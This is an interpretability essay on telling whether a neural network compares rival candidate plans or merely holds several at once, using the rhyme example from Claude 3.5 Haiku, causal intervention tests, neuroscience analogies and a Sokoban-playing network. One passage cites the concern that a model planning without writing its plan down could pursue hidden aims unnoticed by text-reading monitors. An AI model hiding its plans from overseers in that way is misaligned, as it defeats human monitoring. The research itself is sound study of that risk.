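# Causal tests for whether a neural network compares candidate plans or only holds several at once

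## Comparing candidate plans versus merely holding several at once

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time and doesn't have to plan how a sentence will end before starting it. Yet researchers find traces in the model's internal activity of words that come much later, and sometimes of several candidates for the same position. The network may compare these candidates or only hold them at once, and the finished text looks the same in both cases.

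The best-known case is a rhyming experiment in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku a line ending in "grab it" and found internal signals for both "rabbit" and "habit" before the model began the next line, which it ended with "rabbit". When they suppressed the "rabbit" signal, the line ended with "habit". They took this as a sign that the model was "considering multiple alternatives". That may be right, but at least four mechanisms would produce the same observations.

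Candidates, such as "rabbit" and "habit", are possible continuations, moves, answers or plans that a network represents before it produces output. Co-activation means only that representations of two or more candidates are active in the same computation. A score is an internal quantity that represents how good a candidate is, and it can change while the candidate stays the same. Comparison is a computation in which the choice depends on the candidates' relative scores.

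### From text to the next word

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. It keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, at each token's position. Every layer reads the stream and adds its own result, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the input and the results of all earlier layers.

Each layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention brings information to each position by taking a weighted average of information from that position and all earlier ones. The MLP then transforms the information at each position separately.

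After the last layer, the network turns the residual stream into one number for each token in its vocabulary, called the token's logit. The softmax function converts logits $z$ into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The odds of "rabbit" against "habit" are therefore $e^{z_r - z_h}$, which depend only on the difference between their logits. So every language model trivially compares tokens at its last step. The interesting possibility is that the network compares candidate rhymes earlier and uses the result to choose the words that lead up to the rhyme.

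A feature is a direction or unit in the network's activations that responds to one recognisable concept, such as the word "rabbit". The survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, adds the causal requirement that changing the feature should change the behaviour associated with the concept.

### Four accounts of the same line

In the simplest account, the network scores each ending independently and never compares them. The "rabbit" features raise the logit of "rabbit", the "habit" features raise the logit of "habit", and neither affects the other. "Rabbit" wins because its total is larger. If the "rabbit" features are removed, "habit" moves from second to first with its logit unchanged. Independent scoring can also explain why the earlier words lean towards the ending. The "rabbit" features slightly raise the logit of "like", and once "like a starving"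 has been written, the text itself makes an animal more likely.

On the account of compared scores, the candidates do interact. Each has a score for how well it would serve as the ending, and a later computation uses both scores to select the higher-scoring candidate, which then guides the rest of the line. Raising the score of "habit" above the other candidate's would therefore remove the push behind "starving", even though "habit" is unrelated to that word. Under independent votes, "starving" would keep its push and only face stronger competition at the output.

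Under mutual suppression, each candidate's activation reduces the other's. Suppose, for illustration, that "rabbit" receives an input of 3 and "habit" an input of 2, and each loses half of the other's activation. The two settle at about 2.67 and 0.67, so a lead of 1 becomes a lead of 2. If each instead loses 0.7 of the other's activation, "habit" drops to zero. Inhibition strong enough for the strongest candidate to reduce the rest to zero is called winner-take-all. In either case, removing "rabbit" makes "habit" more active than it was. Information in a transformer runs one way through the layers, so within a single token this mutual suppression would have to happen over successive layers.

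The remaining possibility is a single plan with a fallback. In this case, "rabbit" alone influences the line, and "habit" is active only because features for the rhyming sound activate any word with the right ending. When the experimenters remove "rabbit", later layers use the sound to produce another rhyme, which happens to be "habit".

Networks do recover from damage in ways that look like this. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that knocking out one attention layer causes another to compensate by increasing its effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports the same kind of recovery, though imperfect and noisy, in later layers of several models.

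Components may not really switch on after a deletion, though. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) point out in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that a single deletion cannot distinguish a component that starts up as a replacement from one that was already counteracting the deleted signal and now has less to counteract. In four models that judged statements true or false, they gradually reduced the signal in the one or two neurons that carried most of the verdict. A replacement's response should stay flat until the reduction reaches some threshold, then rise. Instead, 68 of the 81 downstream components they could test responded roughly in proportion to the change, 52 of them in the direction opposite to the signal.

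That is decent evidence, at least on this task, against assuming a dormant fallback whenever a network recovers. It isn't evidence of rival candidates, because a component can oppose an answer without representing a different one. Lindsey and colleagues noticed such a late feature for "rabbit", which activates right before the word and lowers its logit.

The accounts can also mix. If the strength of a candidate's activation carries its score, then mutual suppression is one way of comparing scores.

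### Why the difference matters for search

A network searches among plans if it has several options and selects one of them based on its value. Co-activation shows only that the network has several options.

Independent votes don't amount to search, because the size of a vote need not reflect how good the candidate is. "Rabbit" may get a larger vote simply because it often appears near "carrot" in the training text. When candidates suppress each other, the network does select one, but the strongest candidate may be strong for that same reason. A network with a fallback has only one working option at a time. A network is searching only if it compares the candidates' scores and those scores track how good each ending would be.

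The difference shows when the goal changes. Suppose the user adds that the poem must not mention animals. In a network that selects by value, lowering the score of "rabbit" is enough to remove everything that served that plan. In a network that adds up votes, training must have taught the network to respond to the new instruction by separately weakening the votes for "like", for "starving" and for the rhyme. The second network might still handle familiar instructions, but there is less reason to expect it to handle unfamiliar ones.

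In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) raise the safety concern that a model able to plan without writing its plan down could pursue hidden aims unnoticed by monitors who read its text. If such a model also chose among hidden plans by how it valued them, a monitor would need to know how it assigned that value, and finding one plan would not reveal this.

### The tools for looking inside

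Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so they are poor units for this kind of work. Researchers therefore train a transcoder, an auxiliary model that takes the same input as an MLP and reproduces its output using many features, few of which are active at once. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature can also contribute to the MLP outputs of later layers.

Researchers use these features to draw an attribution graph for one prompt. Its nodes include the input tokens, the active features and the output logits, and each edge gives the amount that one node directly adds to another. A feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the rabbit graph.

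Sums suit the account of independent votes very well. A comparison could easily escape them, for two reasons that Ameisen and colleagues discuss themselves.

One limitation is that the graphs show only active features by default. If one candidate plan completely suppresses another, the graph omits both the suppressed candidate and the suppression. The researcher then has to guess which missing feature to look for, or find it by contrasting two prompts.

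The method also cannot explain why the network attended where it did, because it records the attention weights on a prompt and holds them fixed. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year in which World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options. The graph traces the answer "B" to features for a token that follows "(b)" but leaves out how the model picked 1945, which is the choice among candidates. Attention is a natural place for such a choice to happen because the weights sum to one, so any position that gains weight takes it from others.

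An attribution graph describes a stand-in for the model. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer test model with transcoder features, the most likely next token stayed the same on only about half of their test prompts. They add correction terms for each prompt, which make the outputs match, but the stand-in may still produce those outputs by a different mechanism. A graph is therefore best treated as a hypothesis to test by intervening on the original model.

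Researchers intervene on a network in three main ways. Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations while the network runs, to strengthen or weaken a concept. Ablation sets an activation or weight to zero to see what depends on it. Activation patching replaces an activation with the one recorded on a different input.

Lindsey and colleagues used a method close to patching on a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They turned down the features for Texas and put in features for California taken from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". A swap like this is much stronger evidence that the model uses these features to produce its answer than the mere presence of a "Texas" feature, because the answer changed to match the substituted state.

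### Why decoding a candidate is not enough

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a network's activations, such as a word's part of speech or the word that will end the next line. If it predicts well, the activations contain information about the property, but the network may not use that information. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, calls this disconnect between the probe and the original model a main limitation of the approach.

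Barez and colleagues list several ways in which an accurate probe can mislead. It may detect something that merely correlates with the property, or information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. A sufficiently flexible probe can also compute the property itself. Comparing the probe's accuracy with that of a second probe trained on random labels is a partial safeguard, but it only checks whether the information is present.

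Experiments support the concern that a probe can rely on features the model doesn't use. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compares features that matter to both the probe and the model with features that matter only to the probe. Ablating the shared features flipped the model's output far more often than ablating equally large sets of probe-only or random features.

Probe accuracy and causal effect can differ in both directions. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) finds final-layer positions where a probe reads the count accurately but patching no longer changes the answer. In the middle layers, it finds positions where patching flips the answer even though probes recover little about the count.

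Like a candidate, a score can be decodable from a model without affecting its choice. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) describes a model that always picks the first class, even though the logit of the second class determines the right answer exactly.

Another weakness of a probe for the margin, the difference between the leading candidate's score and the runner-up's, is that it can succeed even if the network never subtracts one score from the other. Suppose one linear probe reads the score of "rabbit" from the activations $x$ as $u \cdot x$, and another reads the score of "habit" as $v \cdot x$. Then $(u - v) \cdot x$ is also a linear probe, and it gives the difference between the scores by doing the subtraction itself.

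If removing a piece of information doesn't change the network's behaviour, the network may still have been using it. Barez and colleagues note that a redundant copy or another pathway can preserve the behaviour.

### Latent planning, with no rival required

Hanna and Ameisen build their definition of latent planning, meaning planning that the model does not write out, on this distinction between decoding and use. A model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on would let a probe predict its future tokens perfectly, and it needs no plan to do so. They therefore ask for a representation of some token or concept $t$ that meets two causal conditions:

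- Forward planning: the representation causes the model to output $t$ at a later position, beyond the very next token.
- Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to output a context that licenses $t$, so that the words in between prepare for it.

The second condition matters most because a model can represent a later word without that representation affecting the words before it. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", and ablating that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But "is" would come next whatever the capital, so the representation probably hasn't shaped the words in between, and this is only forward planning. In "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", however, a representation of "accountant" can make the model write "an" instead of "a", as it does in the larger models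 that Hanna and Ameisen tested.

Neither condition mentions a rival. A model that has only ever represented "accountant", and that writes "an" because of it, satisfies both.

Other definitions also leave out a second option. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) requires a feature that points towards a future token. Suppressing that feature must change the next token, change at least one intermediate token, and remove the future token from the text. The definition doesn't specify what should replace the future token, so a line that loses "rabbit" passes whether it then ends in "habit" or in a word the network had never represented. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) refers to internal representations of future outputs that causally shape generation, but doesn't mention a second option either.

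The definitions are meant to separate planning from improvisation, where the model finds its rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line. They do that, but a network can meet all of them without comparing anything. A model that weighed two candidates for the next token and picked the better one would be comparing without planning, because it would fail the forward condition.

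## Three intervention tests and the explanations each can rule out

Independent votes, compared scores, mutual suppression and a single plan with a fallback can all produce the same activations for "rabbit" and "habit", and the same line of verse. They come apart when a researcher changes one candidate and observes what happens to the other. Three such changes are useful:

- Score test: make a candidate better or worse without changing what it is, and check whether some internal quantity follows.
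- Inhibition test: weaken one candidate inside the network, and check whether its rival's internal activation rises.
- Flip test: change one candidate's score, and check whether the final choice switches.

The three tests combine ideas from several sources, mostly research on how brains choose between options. Mysore and Kothari (2020), in *Mechanisms of competitive selection*, come closest to describing the full set. They propose that a brain circuit encodes each option's "norm", its worth on a common scale, and compares the options by having each one inhibit the others in proportion to its norm. Their experimental predictions are organized around six components of selection, such as comparison and a single final output, rather than around these three tests.

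### One reach plan or two

The question about "rabbit" and "habit" was asked earlier about monkeys. In *Neural correlates of reaching decisions in dorsal premotor cortex*, Cisek and Kalaska (2005) recorded neurons while a monkey saw two possible targets for its hand and didn't yet know which was correct. Of the neurons tuned to a reach direction, 43% fired if one of the targets lay near their preferred direction, and together they carried two directional signals at once. *Should I stay or should I go?* summarises what happened next: when a further cue identified the target, the signal for that reach grew and the other shrank. This looks like co-activation followed by suppression.

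But the studies that found two simultaneous plans used single-electrode recordings averaged over many trials. Dekleva, Kording and Miller (2018), in *Single reach plans in dorsal premotor cortex during a two-target task*, showed how such an average can mislead. They simulated a monkey that only ever plans one reach but nearly always starts with the same target, say the right one, and switches if the cue points left. A neuron that prefers rightward reaches then fires early in the trial whether the final reach is to the left or the right. Cisek and Kalaska had devised a control analysis to detect guessing, but it wrongly indicated two simultaneous plans in these data, though it gave the right answer when the simulated guesses were unbiased.

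Dekleva and colleagues then recorded over a hundred neurons at once in each of two macaques, which let them look at single trials. They scored the activity from 0 to 1, with higher scores for activity that resembled both reach plans. In simulations of monkeys with two plans, 84% and 87% of the activity scored above 0.2, compared with 6% and 3% in the real monkeys. The researchers acknowledge that the task may have encouraged a simpler strategy than earlier experiments did, because it required no memorising and put little time pressure on the monkeys.

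Averages can mislead in the same way about networks. Averaged over a hundred prompts, "rabbit" and "habit" can both appear at half strength even if each prompt activated only one of them. But a network gives essentially the same activations each time it reads the same prompt, so researchers can check whether both are active on a single prompt before running any of the three tests.

### Accumulators that compete

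Two options that are active together may still not interact, and psychologists have models of both cases. In a race model, each option gathers evidence in its own accumulator, independently of the others, and the first to reach a threshold wins. Usher and McClelland (2001), in *The time course of perceptual choice*, proposed accumulators that leak and compete. *The Effects of Evidence Bounds on Decision-Making* gives the equations for two options with activations $x_1$ and $x_2$:

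$$dx_1 = (\mu_1 - k x_1 - w x_2)\,dt + \sigma\,dW_1$$
$$dx_2 = (\mu_2 - k x_2 - w x_1)\,dt + \sigma\,dW_2$$

Here $\mu$ is the evidence for an option, $k$ is the rate at which its activation decays, $w$ is the strength of inhibition from its rival, and the last term is random noise. If $w$ is zero, the accumulators are independent. The inhibition test is meant to show whether a network has anything like $w$.

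Choices alone are a poor guide to how a decision system is wired. *Decision-making and action selection in insects* describes analyses in which three arrangements, with suitable settings, reduce approximately to the same one-dimensional model: accumulators that inhibit each other, accumulators that inhibit each other's inputs, and accumulators that share a common pool of inhibition. Psychologists can also use reaction times. *Mutual inclusivity improves decision-making by smoothing out choice's competitive edge*, for example, uses simulated accumulators to distinguish weaker inhibition from a lower threshold for responding. A transformer runs the same number of layers for every token, so it has no comparable reaction time, but a researcher can set $x_1$ directly.

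### The score test

In the score test, a researcher changes the consequences of choosing a candidate that the network already represents. In chess, moving one distant piece can turn a winning capture into a losing one, although the capture is the same move. In the rhyming example, the user could ask for a poem that ends on something a doctor would warn against, which favours "habit" without mentioning animals. The researcher then looks for an internal quantity that rises for candidates whose prospects improved and falls for those whose prospects worsened, while the features that identify each candidate stay active.

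Neuroscientists have a precedent for this. Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain area just above the eyes, encode the rewards that an animal associates with odours. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* reports that this encoding weakens once the animal has drunk its fill of the juice that goes with an odour, which changes the odour's value but not the odour itself.

A network that passes this test has more than a label for "rabbit" or a record of how often "rabbit" follows "carrot". But passing doesn't rule out any of the four accounts. If the network uses independent votes, the vote for an ending could still shrink when that ending gets worse. A network with a single plan and a fallback could also have a score for its one plan, so the researcher needs to find a score for the rival too.

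### The inhibition test

In this test, the researcher turns down candidate A's features, leaves candidate B's alone, and measures B's activation in later layers. B's activation stays the same under independent votes but rises under mutual suppression. It may also stay the same under compared scores, because a later computation can subtract one score from the other without changing either. If B is a fallback, its activation stays flat until A's is nearly gone, then rises.

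Winner-take-all inhibition can also produce that last pattern, because it too has a threshold. In the earlier example, "rabbit" receives an input of 3, "habit" receives an input of 2, and each is reduced by 0.7 times the other's activation. "Habit" therefore stays at zero until "rabbit" falls below about 2.86. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) found this kind of inhibition in an artificial network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

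Running the test in reverse helps distinguish mutual suppression from a fallback. If the researcher holds "habit" at 1, mutual suppression lowers "rabbit" from 3 to 2.3, while a fallback that activates only when "rabbit" fails would leave "rabbit" at 3.

Recording without intervening can't settle which explanation is right. In *Signatures of Value Comparison in Ventral Striatum Neurons*, Strait, Sleezer and Hayden (2015) recorded 124 neurons in a reward area of the brain while monkeys chose between two gambles. Neurons that fired more for a better second offer tended to fire less for a better first offer, with a correlation of −0.29 between the two effects. This may be a signature of mutual inhibition, as they suggest, but a neuron that simply computes the difference between the two values would also show opposite effects for the two offers.

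*Superior colliculus bidirectionally modulates choice activity in frontal cortex* (Thomas, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports an intervention in mice. The mice felt an object with their whiskers, waited, and licked left or right to report its position. The researchers used light to suppress one side of the superior colliculus, a midbrain area that helps choose such movements. On trials that called for a lick to the opposite side, neurons that preferred that side became less active and neurons that preferred the other side became more active, as mutual suppression predicts.

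The test didn't isolate inhibition, though, because the light suppresses the area by exciting inhibitory cells, and most of the cells it excited already preferred the rival choice. So some of the rival's rise was probably a direct effect of the light. The same thing can happen in a language model if the vector that weakens "rabbit" also points slightly towards "habit". The researcher should subtract the "habit" part of the vector first.

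### The flip test

In the flip test, the researcher changes one candidate's score, leaves the features that identify it alone, and records whether the choice switches.

If the network compares scores, its choice should switch when the margin between "rabbit" and "habit" changes sign, and the support for "starving" should disappear at the same point. If the plans vote independently, the last word can also switch, but the support for "starving" remains. If the plans suppress each other, "rabbit" weakens as "habit" strengthens. If "habit" is only a fallback, it has no working score to raise. Lowering the score of "rabbit" far enough may still switch the line, but the switching point won't depend on how good "habit" is.

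Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, show how to tell a changed score from a damaged comparison. Their monkeys chose between amounts of two juices, shown one after the other. In earlier experiments, the researchers had biased such choices with currents of 25 microamperes or more, and concluded that the currents had altered the values of the offers. Here they used only 5 to 15 microamperes. Applied during the second offer, when the monkey could compare the two, the weak current made choices more erratic but didn't shift the amounts the monkey treated as equal. Applied during the first offer, it didn't make choices more erratic.

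Suppose a graph shows how often the monkey picks juice B as the amount of B grows. Changing a score shifts the curve sideways, while disturbing the comparison flattens it. A flip test on a network should produce a sideways shift. Steering that only makes the network's choices more random will also flip some close ones, but without changing any score.

| Account | Score test: worsen A's consequences | Inhibition test: weaken A, measure B | Flip test: raise B's score |
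|---|---|---|---|
| Independent votes | A's vote may fall or stay | B stays the same | The last word flips, but A still pushes the earlier words |
| Compared scores | A's score falls if the scores track value | B may stay the same | The choice flips, and A's push on the earlier words goes |
| Mutual suppression | A falls if its input tracks value | B rises | The choice flips, and A weakens |
| Single plan with a fallback | A's score may fall | B stays flat, then appears once A is nearly gone | B has no working score to raise |

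To show that a network compares candidates by their value, a researcher therefore needs the score test and at least one of the other two. If the other test is the flip test, it has to measure more than the last word.

### Two networks with the same activations

Suppose a researcher finds "rabbit" with an activation of 1.6 and "habit" with 0.8. In one network the two are independent. In another they inhibit each other and have settled at values that satisfy

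$$x_1 = 2.0 - 0.5\,x_2, \qquad x_2 = 1.6 - 0.5\,x_1.$$

These are the accumulator equations with a decay of 1, an inhibition of 0.5 and no noise, once the activations have stopped changing. Substituting one into the other gives $0.75\,x_1 = 1.2$, so $x_1 = 1.6$ and $x_2 = 0.8$. The independent network has the same values, so no probe can tell the networks apart from these two numbers alone.

Successive layers of a transformer could come close to these values. Three rounds of inhibition already bring the pair from 2.0 and 1.6 to 1.5 and 0.75.

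Now the researcher clamps $x_1$ to zero. In the independent network, "habit" stays at 0.8. In the other network, "habit" loses its inhibitor and doubles from 0.8 to 1.6, which is the effect the inhibition test is meant to detect.

The output is much less informative, because the choice flips in both networks. With the activations as logits, "habit" starts with a probability of 0.31 in both, and the clamp raises it to $e^{0.8}/(e^{0.8}+1) \approx 0.69$ in the independent network and $e^{1.6}/(e^{1.6}+1) \approx 0.83$ in the other.

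The main objection to flip results is that softmax makes the probabilities sum to one, so whatever one token loses, the others gain. Two candidates that never interact inside the network will still appear to compete at its output. A researcher who sees "habit" at 0.83 can't infer inhibition without knowing that independence would have given 0.69.

Every language model divides by a total at its last step, so this division is no evidence about how the model chose its plan, even if it could be called a form of competition. *“Reliable organisms from unreliable components” revisited* describes competition of this kind in brain models, where each unit's activation is divided by the summed activation of its competitors, and cites evidence that this happens throughout the brain.

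### Controls

The simplest way to rule out softmax as the explanation is to measure the rival before the output layer. The researcher also has to keep "rabbit" clamped through the later layers, because those layers may otherwise rebuild it from whatever originally activated it.

A third, unrelated word shows how much of an effect is general. Suppose "Tuesday" has a logit of 0.5 in the independent network and no connection to either rhyme. When "rabbit" goes to zero, the probability of "Tuesday" rises from 0.19 to 0.34, though its activation hasn't changed. If the two rhymes inhibit each other, the activation of "habit" should rise while that of "Tuesday" stays the same. Random vectors of the same length as the steering vector similarly show what any disturbance of that size does.

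Raising both scores equally should not change the choice. In the network with inhibition, adding 0.3 to both inputs raises both activations by 0.2, and the gap between them stays at 0.8. Lowering both scores equally is a better test for a fallback, because "rabbit" would stop determining the choice once its score fell below its own threshold, even though the score for "habit" had fallen by the same amount.

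Swapping the scores should reverse the choice. If "rabbit" receives the input of 1.6 and "habit" the input of 2.0, the activation of "rabbit" settles at 0.8 and that of "habit" at 1.6. The swap uses only values that the network produced itself, so the reversal is unlikely to be caused by damage. If "rabbit" still wins with the lower score, something other than the score must favour it.

If the network compares the two plans, flipping its choice should also require a larger increase in the score of "habit" when "rabbit" has a larger lead. To test this, the researcher raises that score in small steps on many prompts and records the smallest increase that makes "habit" win. If the switch instead depends only on the strength of "rabbit", a fallback is the better explanation.

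Independent votes pass this control too. In the independent network, "habit" wins once its activation rises by more than 0.8. In the network with inhibition, raising its input by more than 0.4 is enough, because the increase also pushes "rabbit" down. In both networks, the required increase is proportional to the gap between the activations, and a researcher rarely knows in advance which ratio to expect. To rule out independent votes, the researcher has to find the flip somewhere before the output, for instance in the loss of support for "starving".

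### Side effects of the intervention

Even a rise measured inside the network can occur without any comparison between plans. In language models, layer normalisation rescales the residual stream by its overall size before later computations use it. Removing "rabbit" usually makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling enlarges everything left, including "habit".

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* works this out for the final normalisation. Let $S$ and $S'$ be the scaling factors before and after an ablation. A token whose own support hasn't changed still has its logit altered by

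$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit}.$$

A ratio of 1.02 raises a logit of 10 to 10.2. The researchers measured the ratio for one attention head in the small model Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most. The ratio was above 1 on about 91% of those tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output from unrelated text, and on all of them when they set the output to zero.

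*Explorations of Self-Repair* attributes possibly 30% of self-repair to this effect, whereas Ahmad and colleagues attribute to it no more than 4.5% of the response they examined in their true-or-false task. A researcher can hold the scaling factors at their original values, or check whether "Tuesday" grew in the same proportion as "habit".

Attention creates a similar problem when the candidates are at different positions, as in a multiple-choice question. Suppose an attention head gives weights of 0.5 to option A, 0.3 to option B and 0.2 to everything else. If the researcher stops the head from attending to A, the weights on B and everything else become 0.6 and 0.4, so both contribute twice as much as before.

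Freezing the attention weights at their original values blocks this route. If B then stops rising, the rise came through attention. It could be an artefact, or attention could be where the network compares its options. Checking whether the weights follow the candidates' scores would help distinguish the two.

Self-repair may keep the choice from flipping even if the network compares scores, because other components can restore "rabbit" after an ablation. *The Hydra Effect* found that late MLP layers push down the most likely token, and Ahmad and colleagues cite an attention head in GPT-2 Small that does the same. Once "habit" takes the lead, such components would suppress it, and its activation in the last layers would understate how much it rose. Measuring soon after the intervention avoids most of these effects.

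Steering can also push a network into states that no real text produces. Ahmad and colleagues propose a scale that shows when this happens. They take a pair of statements, one true and one false, that differ only in the fact asserted. A value of +1 leaves a neuron at its normal activation, 0 puts it midway between its values on the two statements, and −1 gives it the value from the opposite statement. Ablating a neuron moves it to a different point on this scale for each prompt.

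Between doses of +1 and −1, the downstream components responded almost linearly. A line fitted at three doses predicted the responses at two doses in between, typically to within 9% of the response range. Beyond −1, the response levelled off. A flip in the network's choice that happens only far outside the natural range is weak evidence about how the network normally chooses. For rhymes, a sensible maximum dose is the difference between a candidate's activations on a prompt that suits it and on one that doesn't.

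### When activation strength is the score

A sceptic could object that the score test looks for a score that may not exist separately from an option's activation. In an accumulator model, an option's activation is the evidence for it, and nothing else in the model represents how good the option is. If the same is true of "rabbit", then lowering its score is the same intervention as weakening its features, and the flip test is only an ablation.

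I think the sceptic is right that a score needn't have its own location.

If the strength of "rabbit" behaves like a score, it should fall when the consequences of choosing "rabbit" get worse, even though the word, the rhyme and the preceding line stay the same.

But the change has to make the candidate worse because of what it would lead to. If the user writes "no animals", the network may weaken every animal word by a learned association, without evaluating any ending. Asking for something a doctor would warn against is a better test, and changing a distant chess piece is better still, because the link between the piece and the capture depends on how the game would continue. Several unrelated ways of worsening the same candidate are more convincing than one, since each would need its own learned association to explain it.

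### Why a failed test leaves comparison open

An inhibition test can miss inhibition if the researcher intervenes at the wrong stage. *Clarifying the role of an unavailable distractor in human multiattribute choice* uses a model in which the options inhibit each other's inputs, but the accumulators are not connected. Each accumulator receives the value of its own option minus a fraction of the average value of the others. If "rabbit" has a value of 2.0, "habit" has a value of 1.6, and the fraction is 0.5, the "habit" accumulator receives 0.6. Clamping the "rabbit" accumulator to zero doesn't change that input, so the test finds no inhibition. Setting the value of "rabbit" to zero one step earlier raises the input to 1.6.

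The network may also have no separate units for each candidate. Azab and Hayden (2017), in *Correlates of decisional dynamics in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex*, recorded 129 neurons while monkeys chose between two gambles that appeared one after the other. They found no sign of a separate pool of neurons for each offer. Largely the same neurons encoded both values, and the comparison seemed to take place among them. In a network organised this way, ablating the units for "rabbit" also damages the representation of "habit", which could hide any release from inhibition.

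A rival that stays active is also not evidence against competition. Mysore and Kothari point out that the losing options only have to stay below the level that triggers an output, not fall to zero.

A flip test can fail because the intervention was too small to overcome the margin between the plans' scores, because the network keeps a second copy of the score, or because the researcher intervened in a layer after the network had selected a plan. A score test can fail because the score isn't a simple direction in the activations, or because the network did not represent the change in consequences. The researcher can check for this last problem by testing whether the network's choices respond to the change.

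A negative result is stronger evidence if the same method has detected inhibition in a network known to have it. A researcher could build a small network with an inhibition of 0.5 between two candidates and run the whole procedure on it. If the procedure misses the inhibition there, its failure to find any in a language model is no evidence that the model has none.

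## A Sokoban-playing network in which one route suppresses another

Outside language models, the clearest evidence that candidate plans compete inside a network comes from one that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares on a small grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. It therefore helps to work out a box's route before moving it.

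In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) introduced the Deep Repeating ConvLSTM (DRC), the type of network that later studies analyzed. They trained it by reward alone, without giving it a model of how moves change the board. DRC(3,3) has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. Because the network is recurrent, its internal state carries over between passes and between moves, so candidate plans have many chances to affect each other.

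Each layer has 32 channels, each of which is a map of the board with one number per square. The network updates these maps with kernels, small tables of weights that compute a square's new value from the old values of that square and its eight neighbours. It uses the same kernels at every square.

### What the first probes found

Guez and colleagues took a behaviourist approach, using the network's play to judge whether it planned. One sign of planning was that it played better with extra time. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC(3,3) and showed it the opening board six extra times before letting it move. This raised the share of medium-difficulty levels it solved by 4.7 percentage points. Without the extra views, the agent often walks in circles before it touches a box, and the group named their post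 *Pacing Outside the Box* after this habit. The extra views removed about three quarters of this early pacing, so the agent probably paces to gain computing time. But extra time would help a network that keeps revising a single plan as much as one that compares several.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on another DRC(3,3) to label each square with the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, or with "never". The decoded routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In some levels the agent first formed a short route that couldn't work and then replaced it with a longer one, which the researchers read as a sign that it evaluates its plans. The plans became more accurate over 15 extra passes.

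To check that the agent uses these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route to the same place. The agent normally takes the short route. They added the probe's "never" direction at the squares of the short route and, at the start of the long route, a vector for the correct first step. When they did this in the third layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8% of the levels that tested its own path and pushed the box along the long route in 80.6% of those that tested a box's path. With random vectors of similar length, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%.

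So the decoded plan steers the agent. But the experiment wasn't designed to show whether the two routes compete, because it erased one route and started drawing the other at the same time. A test for inhibition would have erased only the short route.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained a probe that could predict over 90% of box movements 50 steps ahead. They looked for a comparison between plans, but found no mechanism for comparing values and no plans represented simultaneously. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search among plans.

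The agent's behavior on one of the researchers' own test levels hinted at competition between paths. The level offered two equally good paths, and the agent took three steps to the right, walked back and went left. When the researchers used a probe to strengthen either path on the first step, the agent stuck to that path.

Their method could easily have missed a contest between routes. They excluded the first five steps of each level from the probe's data because the plan was still forming, and their probe gives only the most likely direction for each square. Later work on the same network found two directions competing at one square, with the contest ending within the first few steps.

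### Moves stored as activations

That later work is *Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), which became the conference paper *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The researchers inspected all 96 channels by hand and found that 59 of them, which they call path channels, hold parts of the plan. For example, high activation in a "box down" channel at a square means that the agent will push a box down from that square. A route is a chain of neighbouring squares, each with an active channel that points to the next.

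Rival routes are unusually easy to see in this network. If a box could go either down or right, the "box down" and "box right" channels are both active at the box's square. The channel and the square identify the candidate, and the activation gives its strength.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested their channel labels by editing the channels on 10,000 moves to try to make the agent take a different action. The edits worked 86.3% of the time in the box-movement channels and 88.1% in the box- and agent-movement channels together. In the agent-movement channels alone they worked only 53.2% of the time, partly because those channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box. Edits to the "pooled next action" channels worked best, at 99.7%, but these channels spread the chosen move across the board for the final layers to read, so this result doesn't show how the network chose the move.

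The researchers also removed the channels' memory by replacing their activations with those the network would compute from the previous board alone, starting with an empty state. Doing this to the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, against 10.5% for the other 37 channels. When the researchers matched the group sizes by using a random 37 path channels, the solve rate still fell by 41.3%. The network therefore stores its plan mostly in the path channels, whether or not it also stores rival plans there.

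### How the network builds a route

The first kernels start routes at both ends by activating a few squares leading away from each box and a few leading into each target. Other kernels then extend these fragments one square at a time, forward from the box and backward from the target, until the two meet.

The kernels that extend a route in a straight line have larger weights than those that turn it, so a route tends to run straight until something stops it. Walls, targets and boxes add negative values to the path channels, which keeps a route from running through a wall or past its target.

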